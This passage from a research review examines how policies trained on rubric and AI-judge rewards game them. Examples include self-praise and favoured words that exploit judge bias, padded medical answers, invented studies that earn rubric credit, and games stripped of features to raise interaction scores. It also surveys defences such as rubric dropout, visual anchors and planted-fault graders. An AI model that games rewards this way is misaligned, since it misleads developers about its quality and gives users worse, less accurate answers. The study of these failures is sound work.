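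The policy exploited the bias in six of eight runs. On instruction-following tasks, it adopted the favoured words at about step 116, the format at step 301 and self-praise at step 478. This order matches how strongly each feature was associated with good answers in the first 60 steps. The odds of finding the favoured words were 1.09 times as high in good answers as in bad ones, compared with 0.86 for the format and 0.53 for self-praise. GRPO reinforces an answer as a whole, so it also reinforces features that tend to appear in good answers, whereas a feature that tends to appear in bad answers spreads only if the bonus alone raises the reward enough.

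This implies that shortcuts that look like good work are the most likely to spread early. They can still reduce performance substantially. After training on medical conversations with a bonus for self-praise, a model scored 36.1 on HealthBench. It scored 47.4 after the same training without the bonus, and 42.8 before any training.

### Meeting the criteria with a worse answer

Mahmoud and colleagues also had the three reference judges evaluate answers from the untrained model and from the final model of the medical run that used the strong judge. When the judges used the rubric, they preferred the trained model's answer on 85.8% of prompts, but when they compared answers without it, they preferred the untrained model's answer on 78.4%.

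Without the rubric, the judges also rated each answer from 1 to 7 on several qualities.

| Quality | Untrained | Trained | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 | +1.07 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 | −0.85 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 | −2.91 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 | −1.10 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 | −0.15 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 | −1.02 |

The researchers suggest this happened because the rubrics mostly rewarded answers for including things. In a sample of 12,956 criteria, those that required something to be present carried 90.2% of the weight, and those about avoiding errors or unwanted content carried 8.6%. After training, answers met 42.5% of the first group, up from 27.6%, and 49.6% of the second, down from 51.6%. The largest gain was on safety disclaimers, such as advice to see a doctor, which rose from 25.6% to 60.4%. The average answer grew from 2,086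 to 5,778 characters.

The longer answers contained more false claims, but mainly because they contained more claims. When the answer to a prompt met more of the criteria for including content, it also tended to make more false claims (a correlation of 0.20). The proportion of false claims showed no such relationship. Points for easy inclusions can also offset a serious omission, as the section on granularity described.

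This explanation is plausible, but the researchers did not test it by training on a rubric with more penalties. They link a milder decline on HealthBench questions, where the overall rating fell by 0.24, to HealthBench's more balanced rubrics. But those rubrics can't explain the ratings, because the policy had not trained on them and the judges giving the ratings did not see them. The difference must come from the questions or from how the policy answers them.

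*When Rubrics Fail: Hallucinations Reveal Blind Spots in Medical AI Evaluation* (Farrow, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives more direct evidence of what rubrics miss, without training a model. The researchers planted one error in a medical answer, such as a dose a hundred times too high, and left the rest unchanged. Twelve clinical reviewers checked a sample and judged in 80.3% of their reviews that the error would change the diagnosis or treatment. On three medical benchmarks, the most common result was a tie between the rubric scores of the original and altered answers. With ties counted as half a success, HealthBench's rubrics ranked the original above the altered answer 59.9% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Rubrics worked best when a criterion named the exact fact that the error changed. They rarely caught wrong doses, which are hard to list in advance.

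In *Recursive Reward Improvement via Adversarial Meta-Prompt Evolution*, Dai, Liu and colleagues (2026) collected 12,147 failures that arose during training in medicine, law, finance and other professional subjects. In each case, the answer with the highest rubric score lost a comparison made without the rubric. They then used GPT-5.5 to assign a cause to each failure.

| Cause | Share of cases |
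|---|---|
| Wrong or unsafe content that no criterion penalised | 33% |
| Loosely worded criteria | 29% |
| The comparison without the rubric was itself wrong | 17% |
| A criterion that was wrong, outdated or too narrow | 14% |
| Credit for invented evidence | 6% |
| No criterion for something the answer needed | 1% |

Missing penalties were a far bigger problem than missing requirements, which supports Mahmoud and colleagues' explanation. A demanding criterion can also encourage models to fabricate evidence. One rubric required named studies with sample sizes on a question for which no such trials existed. An answer with made-up studies scored 0.69, while an answer that reported the lack of trials scored 0.14.

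### Is judging without a rubric a sound standard?

The case that training made answers worse depends on judges who had general criteria but no rubric for the specific question. Mahmoud and colleagues gave them five qualities to assess and described what different scores meant for each. Padding lowers an answer's score on two of these, conciseness and relevance. They also told the judges to count false claims and to rank a long list with several errors below a shorter, accurate answer. These instructions amount to a general rubric that penalises the way the trained model writes. The 78.4% figure therefore reflects the weight the instructions gave to brevity and accuracy, and a reader who wanted a thorough answer might choose differently.

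The fall in factual correctness is harder to dismiss, since all three judges reported it. The judges also preferred the shorter answers, whereas Dai and colleagues found that comparisons without a rubric tend to favour longer or tidier ones. They also found that such comparisons can't verify legal rules, thresholds or arithmetic. Because of these weaknesses, 17% of their cases turned out not to be failures of the rubric.

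Policies can fool these judges too. Wang and colleagues trained one model with a bonus for self-praise and another without it. The model trained with the bonus scored lower on a test of following instructions (23.7 versus 33.3) but higher on Arena-Hard (10.5 versus 8.5), where a judge compares answers without a task-specific rubric. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of judge errors, describes policies that learned to write answers that also fooled a stronger reference judge. These policies won 89.6% of comparisons on Arena-Hard's creative writing tasks.

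Agreement among several AI judges also doesn't show that people would agree with them. *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* (2026) compared five AI judges with three people on the same answers. On task quality, the judges agreed with people 88% as closely as people agreed with one another. On two rubrics that were more subjective, the figures were only 58% and 66%. In the medical experiments on aggregation described earlier, two judges without a rubric reached opposite conclusions about the same trained model.

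Mahmoud and colleagues checked their reference judges against experts on individual criteria, but not on which whole answer was better. A blind comparison by physicians would be a better test, although it would not settle every case. According to *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (2026), physicians disagreed in 22.5% of the cases that more than one of them graded. Judging without a rubric is therefore useful for detecting that something has gone wrong, but not for measuring precisely how much quality a policy has lost.

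### Stronger judges and stopping early

A stronger judge is the most direct remedy for wrongly credited criteria. It kept the exploitation rate low and reduced the fall in the overall rating from 2.26 to 0.95 points in medicine and from 1.65 to 0.31 in science. But the untrained model still did better in both fields. Even in science, the trained model won only 37.6% of comparisons made without a rubric.

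Having the judge reason before it gives a verdict also helps. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) trained policies with 1.7-billion-parameter judges and evaluated them with a stronger judge, GPT-OSS-120B. When the training judge did not reason, the policy's score from GPT-OSS-120B collapsed while its training reward kept rising. With a reasoning judge, that score peaked higher and then declined less.

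Another option is to stop training before the decline. The training reward gives no warning, because it usually keeps rising, and running three reference judges at every checkpoint is expensive. Mahmoud and colleagues propose a signal that needs no judge, the self-internalization gap. They show the policy the rubric and have it write ten answers to each question. They then calculate how likely the policy would have been to write the same words without seeing the rubric:

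gap = average log-probability per token without the rubric − average with it

The gap is normally negative. As it approaches zero, the policy writes on its own much as it would if it could see the rubric. In all four main runs, the gap had a correlation of 0.91 to 0.97 with the reference reward and peaked within 100 steps of the reward's peak. With the weak judge, the gap peaked in the middle of training and then levelled off or fell.

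Stopping there helped only modestly. In the medical runs with the weak judge, choosing the checkpoint with the highest training reward lost about 0.5 to 1.8 points of reference reward, while choosing the one where the gap peaked lost almost none. The signal also can't detect what the rubric leaves out. With the strong judge, the gap kept closing until the end of a run, even though the answers had become longer and less accurate.

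### Rubric Dropout

A fixed rubric rewards the same shortcut at every step. Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Dropout*, remove a random share of the criteria at each training step and calculate the reward from the rest:

reward = sum of (m × w × c) ÷ sum of (m × w)

As before, w is a criterion's weight and c is 1 if the attempt meets it. The new term m is 1 if the criterion stays in for that step and 0 if it drops out. All attempts at one request have the same criteria, so GRPO can still compare them. If the address criterion drops out of the clinic's rubric for one step, page B, which has a booking button but no address, ties with page A. The criterion returns in later steps, so training still favours pages with an address overall.

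Dropout makes the reward signal noisier but doesn't change its average direction. The noise is greatest for attempts whose advantage depends on one heavily weighted criterion, and smallest for attempts that do better on many criteria. The researchers suggest, as an intuition rather than an established mechanism, that this slows the learning of narrow shortcuts.

They trained models with GPT-4o-mini as the judge and checked them with Claude Sonnet 4.6, which cost at least 20 times as much per token. The table shows Claude's scores for an 8-billion-parameter model on HealthBench's hardest questions and on ResearchQA, a set of research questions. "Late" is the average over steps 400 to 600.

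| Criteria dropped | Medicine, best | Medicine, late | Science, best | Science, late |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 31.2 | 28.2 | 67.5 | 50.4 |
| About 30% | 30.9 | 29.2 | 69.4 | 56.8 |
| About 50% | 31.5 | 30.1 | 69.8 | 57.4 |

Dropout slowed the decline but did not prevent it. It raised the late scores by up to 2 points in medicine and 7 in science, and barely changed the best scores. Stopping the ordinary science run at its best checkpoint would give a model that scores 67.5, ten points above the late average with dropout, so dropout is most useful when developers can't tell when to stop training. Each setting had only one run, and the gains were less consistent in smaller models. Dropping 60% of the criteria did slightly worse than dropping none, and giving more weight to the criteria that best separated the attempts did worse still.

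Near-duplicate criteria weaken dropout. If a rubric includes both "professional finish" and "polished appearance", dropping each criterion independently with probability one half removes both only a quarter of the time. Otherwise, at least one still rewards the same shortcut. Yang and colleagues therefore tried grouping similar criteria and dropping each group as a unit, which further raised scores late in training in both fields and at every model size.

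### Checking the evidence and repairing the rubric

Fan and Yoon's MetaRubric is meant to stop judges from crediting content that isn't there. The judge gives three scores for each criterion: whether the answer satisfies it, whether the required information or action is present, and whether the evidence supports it. The lowest of the three becomes the criterion's score. An answer to the stent patient that never asks for a location should score zero for presence, and so zero for the criterion, even if the judge considers the criterion satisfied.

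The system also pairs each training question with a version in which one relevant fact differs, such as the patient's age, and gives each version its own rubric. A second reward comes from having a small model try to answer factual questions using only the policy's response. Between training stages, the system rewrites unclear criteria and gives more weight to the kinds that the policy often fails.

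MetaRubric beat GRPO with a fixed rubric in every comparison. On PubMedQA, a medical test with an answer key, accuracy rose by 6 to 20 points. However, Dr. GRPO, a variant of the training algorithm, achieved much of the same gain without changing the rubric.

| Model and test | GRPO | Dr. GRPO | MetaRubric |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, PubMedQA | 72.4 | 76.6 | 78.4 |
| Qwen3-4B, hard HealthBench questions | 10.6 | 13.3 | 13.0 |
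| Qwen3-8B, PubMedQA | 70.0 | 76.4 | 76.8 |
| Qwen3-8B, hard HealthBench questions | 7.2 | 9.7 | 10.3 |

Removing the evidence check lowered the smaller model's HealthBench score by only 1.2 points. Keeping the check but freezing the rubric's wording and weights lowered the score by 3.2 points, to slightly below ordinary GRPO's. Each setting had one run, so small differences may be chance.

MetaRubric accepts a rewritten criterion only if it makes the judge agree more closely with a panel of reference judges. *Agreement Without Alignment* (2026) suggests caution here, because it found that clarifying rubrics without human labels made AI judges agree more with one another but not more with people.

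None of these methods penalises an error that nobody anticipated. Farrow and colleagues tried adding a criterion for each kind of error they had planted, which caught 90.6% of fabricated evidence but also flagged real studies as fabricated. Checking each claim against search results caught about 78% of a sample of errors that the rubrics had missed, but also flagged claims in 55.3% of the original answers. A reward that punished every flagged claim would penalise many answers that may have been correct.

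Dai and colleagues look for missing penalties before the policy can exploit them. For each new rubric, one model writes an answer that earns as many points as possible while being as useless as possible, then writes an honest answer without seeing the rubric. If the honest answer doesn't score clearly higher, the system adds criteria that favour it and tries to exploit the rubric again. *RubricArmor* (2026) also repairs rubrics before training.

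On HealthBench Professional, a set of tasks written by physicians, a 9-billion-parameter model scored 42.4 after training on generated tasks and rubrics. Letting the instructions for writing those tasks and rubrics evolve during training raised the score to 50.6, and adding the attacks and repairs raised it to 53.3. However, after the first repair during training, the attacking model still found a new exploit in the repaired rubric in 247 of 293 cases.

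## How are rewards for rendered pages gamed?

A reward for a rendered page usually combines a build, one or more screenshots and sometimes a GUI agent's tests, and a policy can exploit a weakness in any of them. The simplest exploit is code that reads well but displays nothing. ReLook (Li et al.) prevents this by giving no reward for invalid screenshots.

An agent's description of its own work may be wrong, so the judge in *WebCoder* examines only the finished application. *WebCoder* also estimates progress partway through a task, partly from how much of the required content the page contains. An agent could inflate this estimate by pasting in the expected words early. But the adjustments based on the estimate average to zero over an attempt, so they can shift credit between stages without raising the total.

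These safeguards deal with pages that are broken or misdescribed. A harder problem is a page that works and scores well because the policy left things out.

### Simpler pages that pass the checks

In *Catalyzing Interactive HTML Generation Capabilities via High-Fidelity Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained WebCatalyst, a 35-billion-parameter model, mainly to write small browser games. Games need longer tests than most web pages because a fault may appear only after several moves.

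A GUI agent plays each game for up to eight turns. After every action, a judge compares the screenshots from before and after, scores them and writes notes. A final judge reads the scores and notes, but sees no screenshots, and rates the whole game from 0 to 100. Screenshot aesthetics count for 15% of the rating, reliable interaction for 20% and meeting the request for another 20%. The remaining 45% covers visual stability, clear feedback, legibility and progress in the game.

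When this rating was the whole reward, the functionality score on a separate set of 156 game requests rose from 56.1 to 60.5 out of 100, but the aesthetics score fell from 81.5 to 71.3. The researchers found that the policy could raise its interaction score by simplifying the layout and omitting features, which left fewer features that could fail. VisRL's agent score has the same weakness.

The researchers say the decline occurs because the judge overlooks visual faults when a game works better. The weights may also be responsible. Suppose the policy strips the dental clinic's page down to a heading and a booking button. Aesthetics drop from 80 to 60, interaction reliability rises from 70 to 90, and nothing else changes. The rating loses 3 points for aesthetics and gains 4 for reliability, so the plainer page rates 1 point higher even though the judge scored its appearance accurately.

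Tests on ordinary websites did not reveal the problem, because accuracy on WebGen-Bench rose from 48.8% to 52.2% over the same training. Checking the judge against people did not reveal it either. The researchers rated more than 70 games from seven or eight models without knowing which model had made each one, and their ratings correlated at 0.81 with those of the training judge, GPT-5.6 Terra. But the models varied widely in ability, so the correlation is little evidence of how the judge compares a rich game with a stripped-down version by the same policy.

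The aesthetics scores also come from an AI evaluator, in which Qwen3.8-27B played the test games and DeepSeek-V4-Pro reviewed them. Neither model supplied the reward in the main experiment, so the decline is not just an artifact of the training judge. But the researchers report no human ratings of how these games looked, so the size of the decline is uncertain.

### The Visual Anchor

WebCatalyst's remedy is to compare each attempt with a reference page. Before training, GPT-5.5 writes a page for every request. The GUI agent plays it, and the system keeps the screenshot that the judge scored highest. During training, the system picks the best screenshot from each attempt in the same way, and a judge decides how much worse the attempt looks than the reference. This penalty, D, runs from 0 to 100. It is 0 if the attempt looks as good or better, up to 20 if it looks slightly worse, and above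 80 if it looks dramatically worse. The reward is:

reward = (rating − D) ÷ 100

If D is 20 for the stripped-down clinic page and 0 for the original, the stripped-down page goes from 1 point ahead to 19 points behind. The anchor gives the judge a second picture, and it also makes a loss of visual quality count in full instead of at 15%. The experiments don't separate these effects, so a heavier weight on aesthetics might have produced some of the improvement without a reference.

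The table shows the results as the researchers added each component.

| Reward | WebGen-Bench accuracy | Game aesthetics | Game functionality |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 48.8 | 81.5 | 56.1 |
| GUI agent's rating | 52.2 | 71.3 | 60.5 |
| With the model's own earlier pages as references | 55.5 | 82.7 | 57.3 |
| With GPT-5.5's pages as references | 56.8 | 82.3 | 58.2 |
| With GPT-5.5's pages and action-trace credit | 56.9 | 87.5 | 63.2 |

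The anchor restored aesthetics, but functionality in games fell from 60.5 to 58.2, erasing about half of the earlier gain. Some of that gain had presumably come from making the games simpler.

Action-trace credit changes how the reward is divided within a page's code. When an action succeeds, the system records which functions ran. If the page scored above its group's average, those functions get more of the credit, and if it scored below, they get less of the blame. This sped up training, with WebGen-Bench accuracy reaching about 56% at step 30 instead of step 70. It also raised aesthetics by 5 points, though the reason is less clear because the traces follow successful actions, not appearance. Each setting has only one reported result, so part of this may be chance.

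The two kinds of reference did about equally well at first. Later in training, several measures declined when the references were the model's own earlier pages, but held steady when they were GPT-5.5's. This is probably because the penalty applies only when the policy's pages look worse than the references. Once the policy's pages look better, D is 0 for nearly all of them, and the policy can again sacrifice appearance for reliability until its pages look as plain as the references. With better-looking references, this decline stops at a higher visual quality.

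An anchor also depends on the judge that applies it. The researchers repeated the training with other judges, apparently keeping the rest of the method the same.

| Judge | Correlation with people | Game aesthetics | Game functionality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-27B | 0.61 | 75.4 | 62.4 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 0.84 | 83.8 | 61.0 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 0.81 | 87.5 | 63.2 |

Compared with the untrained model, training with the weakest judge raised functionality by 6 points and lowered aesthetics by 6, similar to the results without an anchor.

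### Ranking attempts instead of scoring them

The anchor compares an attempt with a fixed page, whereas *UI2Code^N* (Yang, Hong and colleagues, 2026) compares attempts with one another. Its 9-billion-parameter model writes code to reproduce a web page from a screenshot. This task has a known target, unlike designing the clinic page from a description, but the comparison of rewards is still informative.

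They tested three rewards on a model that had already had supervised fine-tuning. The first used CLIP, a model that measures how similar two images are overall. On both sets of test pages, training on CLIP similarity gave worse results than no reinforcement learning. CLIP is a coarse measure of layout. GPT-5's pages scored 81.6 and Qwen2.5-VL-72B's scored 77.8, although an AI judge considered 89.7% of GPT-5's pages close copies and only 41.9% of Qwen's. Because CLIP barely separates such different work, a policy earns little extra reward for fixing spacing or alignment.

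The second reward was an AI judge's similarity score from 0 to 100. Training with it gave moderate gains when the model wrote a page from scratch. When the model revised an existing draft, the gains were small on synthetic pages, and the model did not consistently beat the fine-tuned model on real pages.

The third reward, which did best on both tasks, is a tournament. The judge looks at the target and two attempts and decides which attempt is closer. Each attempt that renders gets:

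reward = 1 + number of wins + ½ × number of ties

An attempt that fails to render gets a reward of −1. When the model is revising a draft, an attempt that looks worse than the draft gets 0 and is left out of the tournament. Suppose three of four attempts render, and one beats the other two, which tie. The rewards are 3, 1.5, 1.5 and −1, which give advantages of 1.22, 0.17, 0.17 and −1.57.

Yang and colleagues argue that relative judgements are more stable because the judge doesn't need a consistent scale. This fits the evidence that judges are more accurate on pairs than on single pages. However, the experiment may have changed the judge as well as the method. The researchers trained GLM-4.5V on 8,500 examples labelled by Gemini 2.5 Pro before using it for comparisons, which raised its agreement with people from 62% to 94% on 100 test cases. The single scores seem to have come from the model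 without this training. Gemini 2.5 Pro also graded the tests of revised drafts, so part of the improvement there may come from matching Gemini's preferences.

When a tournament compares 16 attempts that all render, the average reward is always 8.5, whether the pages are getting better or worse, so the training curve doesn't show a developer that the whole group is becoming plainer. A bias that affects every comparison, such as a preference for large photographs, also still decides the winners.

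The researchers also checked whether the policy was copying screenshots by fixing elements at exact coordinates, a form of reward hacking that produces a page that looks right at one screen size and breaks at others. The share of elements positioned this way was 0.7% before reinforcement learning and 0.5% after it, so the policy had not adopted this shortcut. The check doesn't cover related shortcuts, such as giving every column a fixed width, which would also make the clinic's text run off a phone screen.

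### Testing the judge on planted faults

Both methods change the reward to make it harder to exploit. *WebGrader* (Chen, Liu and Zhang, 2026) first measures how many faults the reward misses.

The researchers started with 100 requests for web applications, such as shops and project planners, and a working version of each. They made eight copies of each working version, each with one fault in its logic, and ran both versions to confirm that the fault changed what a user would experience. They removed 22 unclear cases, which left 778 faulty copies. They used 60 of the applications and their copies to find the judge's mistakes, 20 to decide which corrections to keep, and 20 for the final test.

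Before inspecting a site, WebGrader uses the request to work out what the site must do. It then writes a browser script for each required task, runs it, records what changed and has a judge decide whether the task succeeded. In one test, a script tried to add a record to a table. The page displayed a success message, but the table still had four rows, so the site failed.

Starting from the request also keeps a policy from gaining by leaving out features, at least those the request implies. If a required control is missing, the task counts as failed. During training, WebGrader's judge first marked 2,159 of 12,124 verdicts inconclusive, and in 1,784 of these the site lacked the control or behaviour being tested. Counting them as failures puts the overall pass rate at about 50%. Ignoring them would have raised it to about 60% and let a policy gain by omitting difficult features.

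Claude Opus 4.8 traced each of the system's mistakes to a stage of the process, such as planning the test or collecting evidence, and proposed a correction. The researchers kept a correction only if it helped on the second group of applications and broke nothing that had worked. WebGrader applies only the corrections relevant to each site. Putting all the corrections into one long prompt barely improved accuracy.

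| Method | Faults caught (of 160) | Working sites accepted (of 20) |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed rules | 20% | 90% |
| GUI agent | 60% | 80% |
| WebGrader, first version | 65% | 80% |
| WebGrader, final version | 85% | 95% |

The GUI agent missed two in five faults, so a policy trained on its verdicts could be rewarded for many broken features. WebGrader still missed 24 faults, mostly in tasks with several steps. Its acceptance rate for working sites is less certain, because it was measured on 20 sites and a different verdict on one would change it by five percentage points.

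Chen and colleagues then trained an 8-billion-parameter model with several rewards. WebGrader's reward weights the script results at 70% and GPT-5.4-mini's appearance score at 30%. GPT-5.4 graded function and appearance on WebGen-Bench, and a second benchmark used fixed browser tests.

| Reward | Functional success | Appearance (of 5) | Fixed tests passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (fine-tuned model) | 33.6% | 2.19 | 25.6% |
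| GUI agent | 42.0% | 3.15 | 33.9% |
| GUI agent and appearance | 42.7% | 3.43 | 29.3% |
| First-version scripts and appearance | 44.1% | 3.46 | 33.5% |
| WebGrader and appearance | 52.0% | 3.48 | 39.9% |

Improving the scripts raised functional success by 7.9 points and left appearance almost unchanged. Scores on the fixed tests rose by 6.4 points, which is stronger evidence because no AI judge decides whether a site passes.

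Rewarding the GUI agent's score did not harm appearance here, although it had with WebCatalyst. The fine-tuned model's sites often failed to render, so making them work probably also made them look better. WebCatalyst started from a model whose games already looked good, so their appearance had more room to get worse. The third row shows the opposite trade-off, since adding an appearance score to the GUI agent's score lowered the share of fixed tests passed from 33.9% to 29.3%. GPT-5.4's functional score rose slightly with the same change, so the AI evaluation did not reflect this decline.

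### What the remedies cost

An anchor acts as a partial answer key, which design tasks otherwise lack. WebCatalyst's judge is instructed not to penalise a page merely for being different, but it compares the page's layout, hierarchy and completeness with those of a single reference. If the clinic's reference has a cartoon hippo and six colourful panels, the judge may rate a version with quiet photographs as unfinished. A suitable reference may also be hard to find. GPT-5.5 could supply pages for a smaller model, but a developer training the best available model has no stronger one to use, and references from the model's own earlier versions failed later in training.

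Playing and scoring the games cost about $1,075 in model calls over 40 training steps and took roughly 40 minutes per step. By comparison, tournaments took only 2.2% of training time in *UI2Code^N*, because writing and rendering the pages takes far longer than judging them. But the judge there had a target screenshot to compare against. Without one, it would have to decide which of two different designs is better, and professional designers often disagree about that.

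Planted faults cover only the kinds of failure that someone anticipated. WebGrader's planted faults include forms that accept invalid entries, searches that return the wrong items and changes that disappear when the page reloads. Each is a single fault in an otherwise working application, whereas a policy's page may have several at once. None is visual, so the appearance score, which makes up 30% of the reward, was not tested this way. WebGrader also stays fixed during training, so if the policy finds a new way to pass a script without doing the task, nothing in the reward will correct it.

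## Does training on rubric rewards produce designs that people prefer?

The best way to test whether training has improved a model's designs is to have people compare designs from before and after training, without knowing which are which. Few researchers have done this for web pages. The most informative test comes from Choubey and colleagues, who trained a 4-billion-parameter model to build and repair landing pages and set their targets before running the experiments.

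### Five layers of checks

The system checks each page in five layers. The table includes the scores of one page that the policy built from a written brief.

| Layer | What it checks | Example score |
|---|---|---|
| Gates and functional tests | The page builds, renders without errors, has a plausible length and works | Gates passed, 0.93 on functional tests |
| Page metrics | Measurements of the rendered page, such as contrast and spacing | 0.89 |
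| Rubric judges | Criteria specific to the brief | 0.76 |
| Relative preference | How often the page beats the policy's other attempts | 0.67 |
| Expert panel | Blinded choices by three to five senior designers | Not in the reward |

The system collects the page metrics in a browser at four widths, from 375 to 1440 pixels. One rubric judge reads the code and the metrics, while the other looks at screenshots. If a program can measure a criterion, its result replaces the judges' verdict. The system strips comments from the code so the policy can't earn points by describing its page as elegant. To measure relative preference, the judges compare 12 pairs from eight attempts instead of all 28 possible pairs.

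### Four tests for entering the reward

A page metric or rubric dimension could enter the reward only if it passed four tests.

| Test | Requirement |
|---|---|
| Agreement | Matches the experts' choice on at least 85% of pairs where its two scores clearly differ |
| Sensitivity | On at least 90% of test pairs, falls when someone plants a fault and recovers after the repair |
| Trap pages | Prefers a page built to game it over a page that experts prefer in at most 20% of pairs |
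| Stability | Agrees with itself at least 90% of the time across repeated renders and judge calls |

A trap page exploits how a metric works. For example, one metric measures whether the gaps on a page follow a consistent scale, and a page with equal gaps can score well on it. On the clinic page, the heading "Opening hours" would then be as far from the hours as from the paragraph above it, which lowers the score on a second metric, proximity.

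Seven of the 16 page metrics passed all four tests: text contrast, spacing scale, type scale, component consistency, hierarchy, responsiveness and accessibility. Line length, colour palette, prominence of the main button, proximity and alignment failed on agreement or trap pages. A metric for tidy use of style names in the code failed because experts judge what they see. The reward also excludes page performance and two measures of how generic a page looks, which don't measure quality. It therefore includes the spacing metric but not proximity, which was meant to detect the equal-gaps trick.

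Six of the ten rubric dimensions passed: hierarchy, layout, typography, colour, responsiveness and accessibility. Copy, craft and conversion (how well the page leads visitors to act) did not. The researchers couldn't test artistic direction because they had only 240 pairs with expert labels. So for the clinic, neither the metric for a prominent booking button nor the rubric dimension for encouraging bookings counted toward the reward.

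The test leaves out pairs to which a metric gives similar scores, so its 85% agreement threshold is easier to meet than it would seem from Peng and colleagues' study, in which designers agreed with one another on only 62% of pairs. Even with all 240 pairs, a measured agreement of 85% has a margin of error of about 4.5 percentage points, so chance may have decided some borderline cases.

### Combining the layers

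The reward multiplies the gates by a weighted sum of the other scores, after subtracting small penalties for long pages and extra turns:

reward = gates × (weighted sum of scores − penalties)

A negative total counts as zero. For the page in the example, the functional tests have a weight of 0.1 and the other three scores have weights of 0.3 each:

reward = 1 × (0.1 × 0.93 + 0.3 × 0.89 + 0.3 × 0.76 + 0.3 × 0.67 − 0.02) = 0.77

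The rubric contributes 0.23 of this. Its weight is lower in most other tasks, and three of the six kinds of training task don't use it.

| Training task | Functional tests | Page metrics | Rubric | Relative preference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repair a broken interaction | 1.0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Repair planted design faults | 0 | 0.8 | 0 | 0.2 |
| Add a component to a design system | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0 |
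| Build a page from a brief | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Build a page in a named style | 0 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Revise a page after a critique | 0 | 0.4 | 0 | 0.6 |

If the six kinds of task were equally common, the rubric's average weight would be 0.15, compared with 0.38 for page metrics. The study therefore tests a mixed reward in which the rubric plays a small part.

Because AI judges still supply some of the reward, the system checks for reward hacking. It suspends a group of tasks for human review if the judges' scores rise over a set number of steps while scores from experts or a held-out judge stay flat or fall. No suspension was unresolved when training ended. The rule depends only on the direction of each trend, so it wouldn't suspend tasks if the judges' scores rose sharply while the experts' scores rose slightly.

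### How the model trained

The policy works on a page for up to 20 turns. It can edit files, build the page, and run some of the functional tests and page metrics, but the full set of graders is hidden from it. It can't process images, so a tool gives it a text report of the rendered page that lists the size of each heading and any element that overflows.

Most of the tasks come from finished pages that a program has damaged with any of 14 kinds of change, such as uneven spacing or reduced contrast. The policy receives only a description of the symptoms. If a repair makes another approved metric worse, the reward is zero, which stops the policy from deleting a faulty section. The difficulty adjusts so that about half of the attempts succeed. This meant that 86% of groups contained both successes and failures, compared with 55% in a simpler method with fixed tasks.

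### What the experts preferred

The main test used kinds of task, planted fault and industry that were not in the training data. Experts compared the trained model with three alternatives. The first was the untrained model with the same tools. The second was trained to write a page in one turn, using 48 example pages, expert-labeled pairs and a short period of GRPO. The third was the untrained model with a system prompt automatically rewritten to improve its results.

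| Trained model compared with | Wins | 95% interval | Comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 60.0% | 55.1% to 64.7% | 400 |
| Single-turn training | 56.9% | 53.4% to 60.3% | 800 |
| Rewritten prompt | 55% | about 48% to 62% | 200 |

Experts preferred the trained model's pages to the untrained model's, but the result only just reached the 60% target. On familiar kinds of task, the trained model won 65.9% of comparisons.

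Disagreement among designers limits how high a win rate can go. Choubey and colleagues don't report how often their panel members agreed with one another. If they agreed only as often as the designers in Peng and colleagues' study, a model whose page the majority preferred every time would still win at most about 75% of individual votes. Compared with that limit, 60% is a real but moderate improvement.

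The rewritten prompt is a more serious challenge to the case for training, because it won 55.1% of comparisons with the untrained model without changing any weights. The trained model's lead over the rewritten prompt could be due to chance, since the interval for its win rate includes 50%. No system combined the trained model with a rewritten prompt, so it is unclear whether the two gains would add up.

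Much of the benefit also depended on the tools, as measured by the researchers' Taste Index, an average of six automatic scores from 0 to 1. Without tools, the trained model kept only 35% of its gain and scored 0.654, almost the same as the model with single-turn training (0.653). It seems to have learned mainly how to inspect and correct a page, and less about how to write a good one on the first attempt. Experts did not judge the pages made without tools, so the effect on their preferences is unknown.

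The automatic scores on unfamiliar tasks suggest which abilities improved.

| Measure | Untrained | Rewritten prompt | Trained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pages that pass the gates | 68% | 74% | 82% |
| Functional tests passed | 48% | 53% | 66% |
| Legibility | 0.73 | 0.77 | 0.82 |
| Hierarchy and composition | 0.59 | 0.62 | 0.69 |
| Rubric score | 0.50 | 0.57 | 0.60 |
| Brief's constraints kept | 0.53 | 0.65 | 0.65 |

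The rewritten prompt raised the rubric score by seven points, compared with ten for training, and its pages followed the brief equally well. Training had a clearer advantage in producing pages that worked and passed the gates.

The gates alone could explain much of the experts' preference. If the experts always chose a page that passed the gates over one that failed, and otherwise chose at random, the trained model would win 57% of comparisons with the untrained model (50% plus half of the 14-point difference in pass rates). The same calculation gives 54.5% against single-turn training and 54% against the rewritten prompt, not far below the actual results. This is only a possible explanation, because the paper doesn't say whether the experts saw any failing pages.

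Choubey and colleagues did not train a version without the rubric, so their experiment can't show what the rubric added. On OpenDesign, their model scored 3.5 points below AesCoder-4B, which Xiao and colleagues trained with a screenshot judge. OpenDesign uses the same judge, which may favor AesCoder-4B. Training also made the pages from Choubey and colleagues' model slightly less distinctive (see the next section).

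### What a rubric adds to fixed rules

*CommerceVibe* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a study of online shopping advertisements, separates the rubric's effect more clearly. The researchers trained a 9-billion-parameter model to write advertisements as web code from product photographs and a request. After supervised fine-tuning on 28,568 examples, they trained three versions of the fine-tuned model with the same data and settings but different rewards.

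One version learned from rules that a program checks on the rendered advertisement. These cover overlapping or overflowing text, contrast, font size, the visibility of the products and the balance of the layout. A second learned from an AI judge, which scored six criteria from 1 to 5: visual appeal, product presentation, readability, marketing relevance, commercial usability and accuracy of the text. The third learned from both, weighted equally. All three used the same gates for broken pages and missing products.

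Five e-commerce designers then rated advertisements for 1,300 requests without knowing which model had made them. Scores are out of 100.

| Training | All requests | 95% interval | One product image | Several product images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning only | 81.6 | 79.9 to 83.2 | 82.1 | 78.2 |
| Rules | 87.3 | 85.9 to 88.5 | 87.9 | 83.0 |
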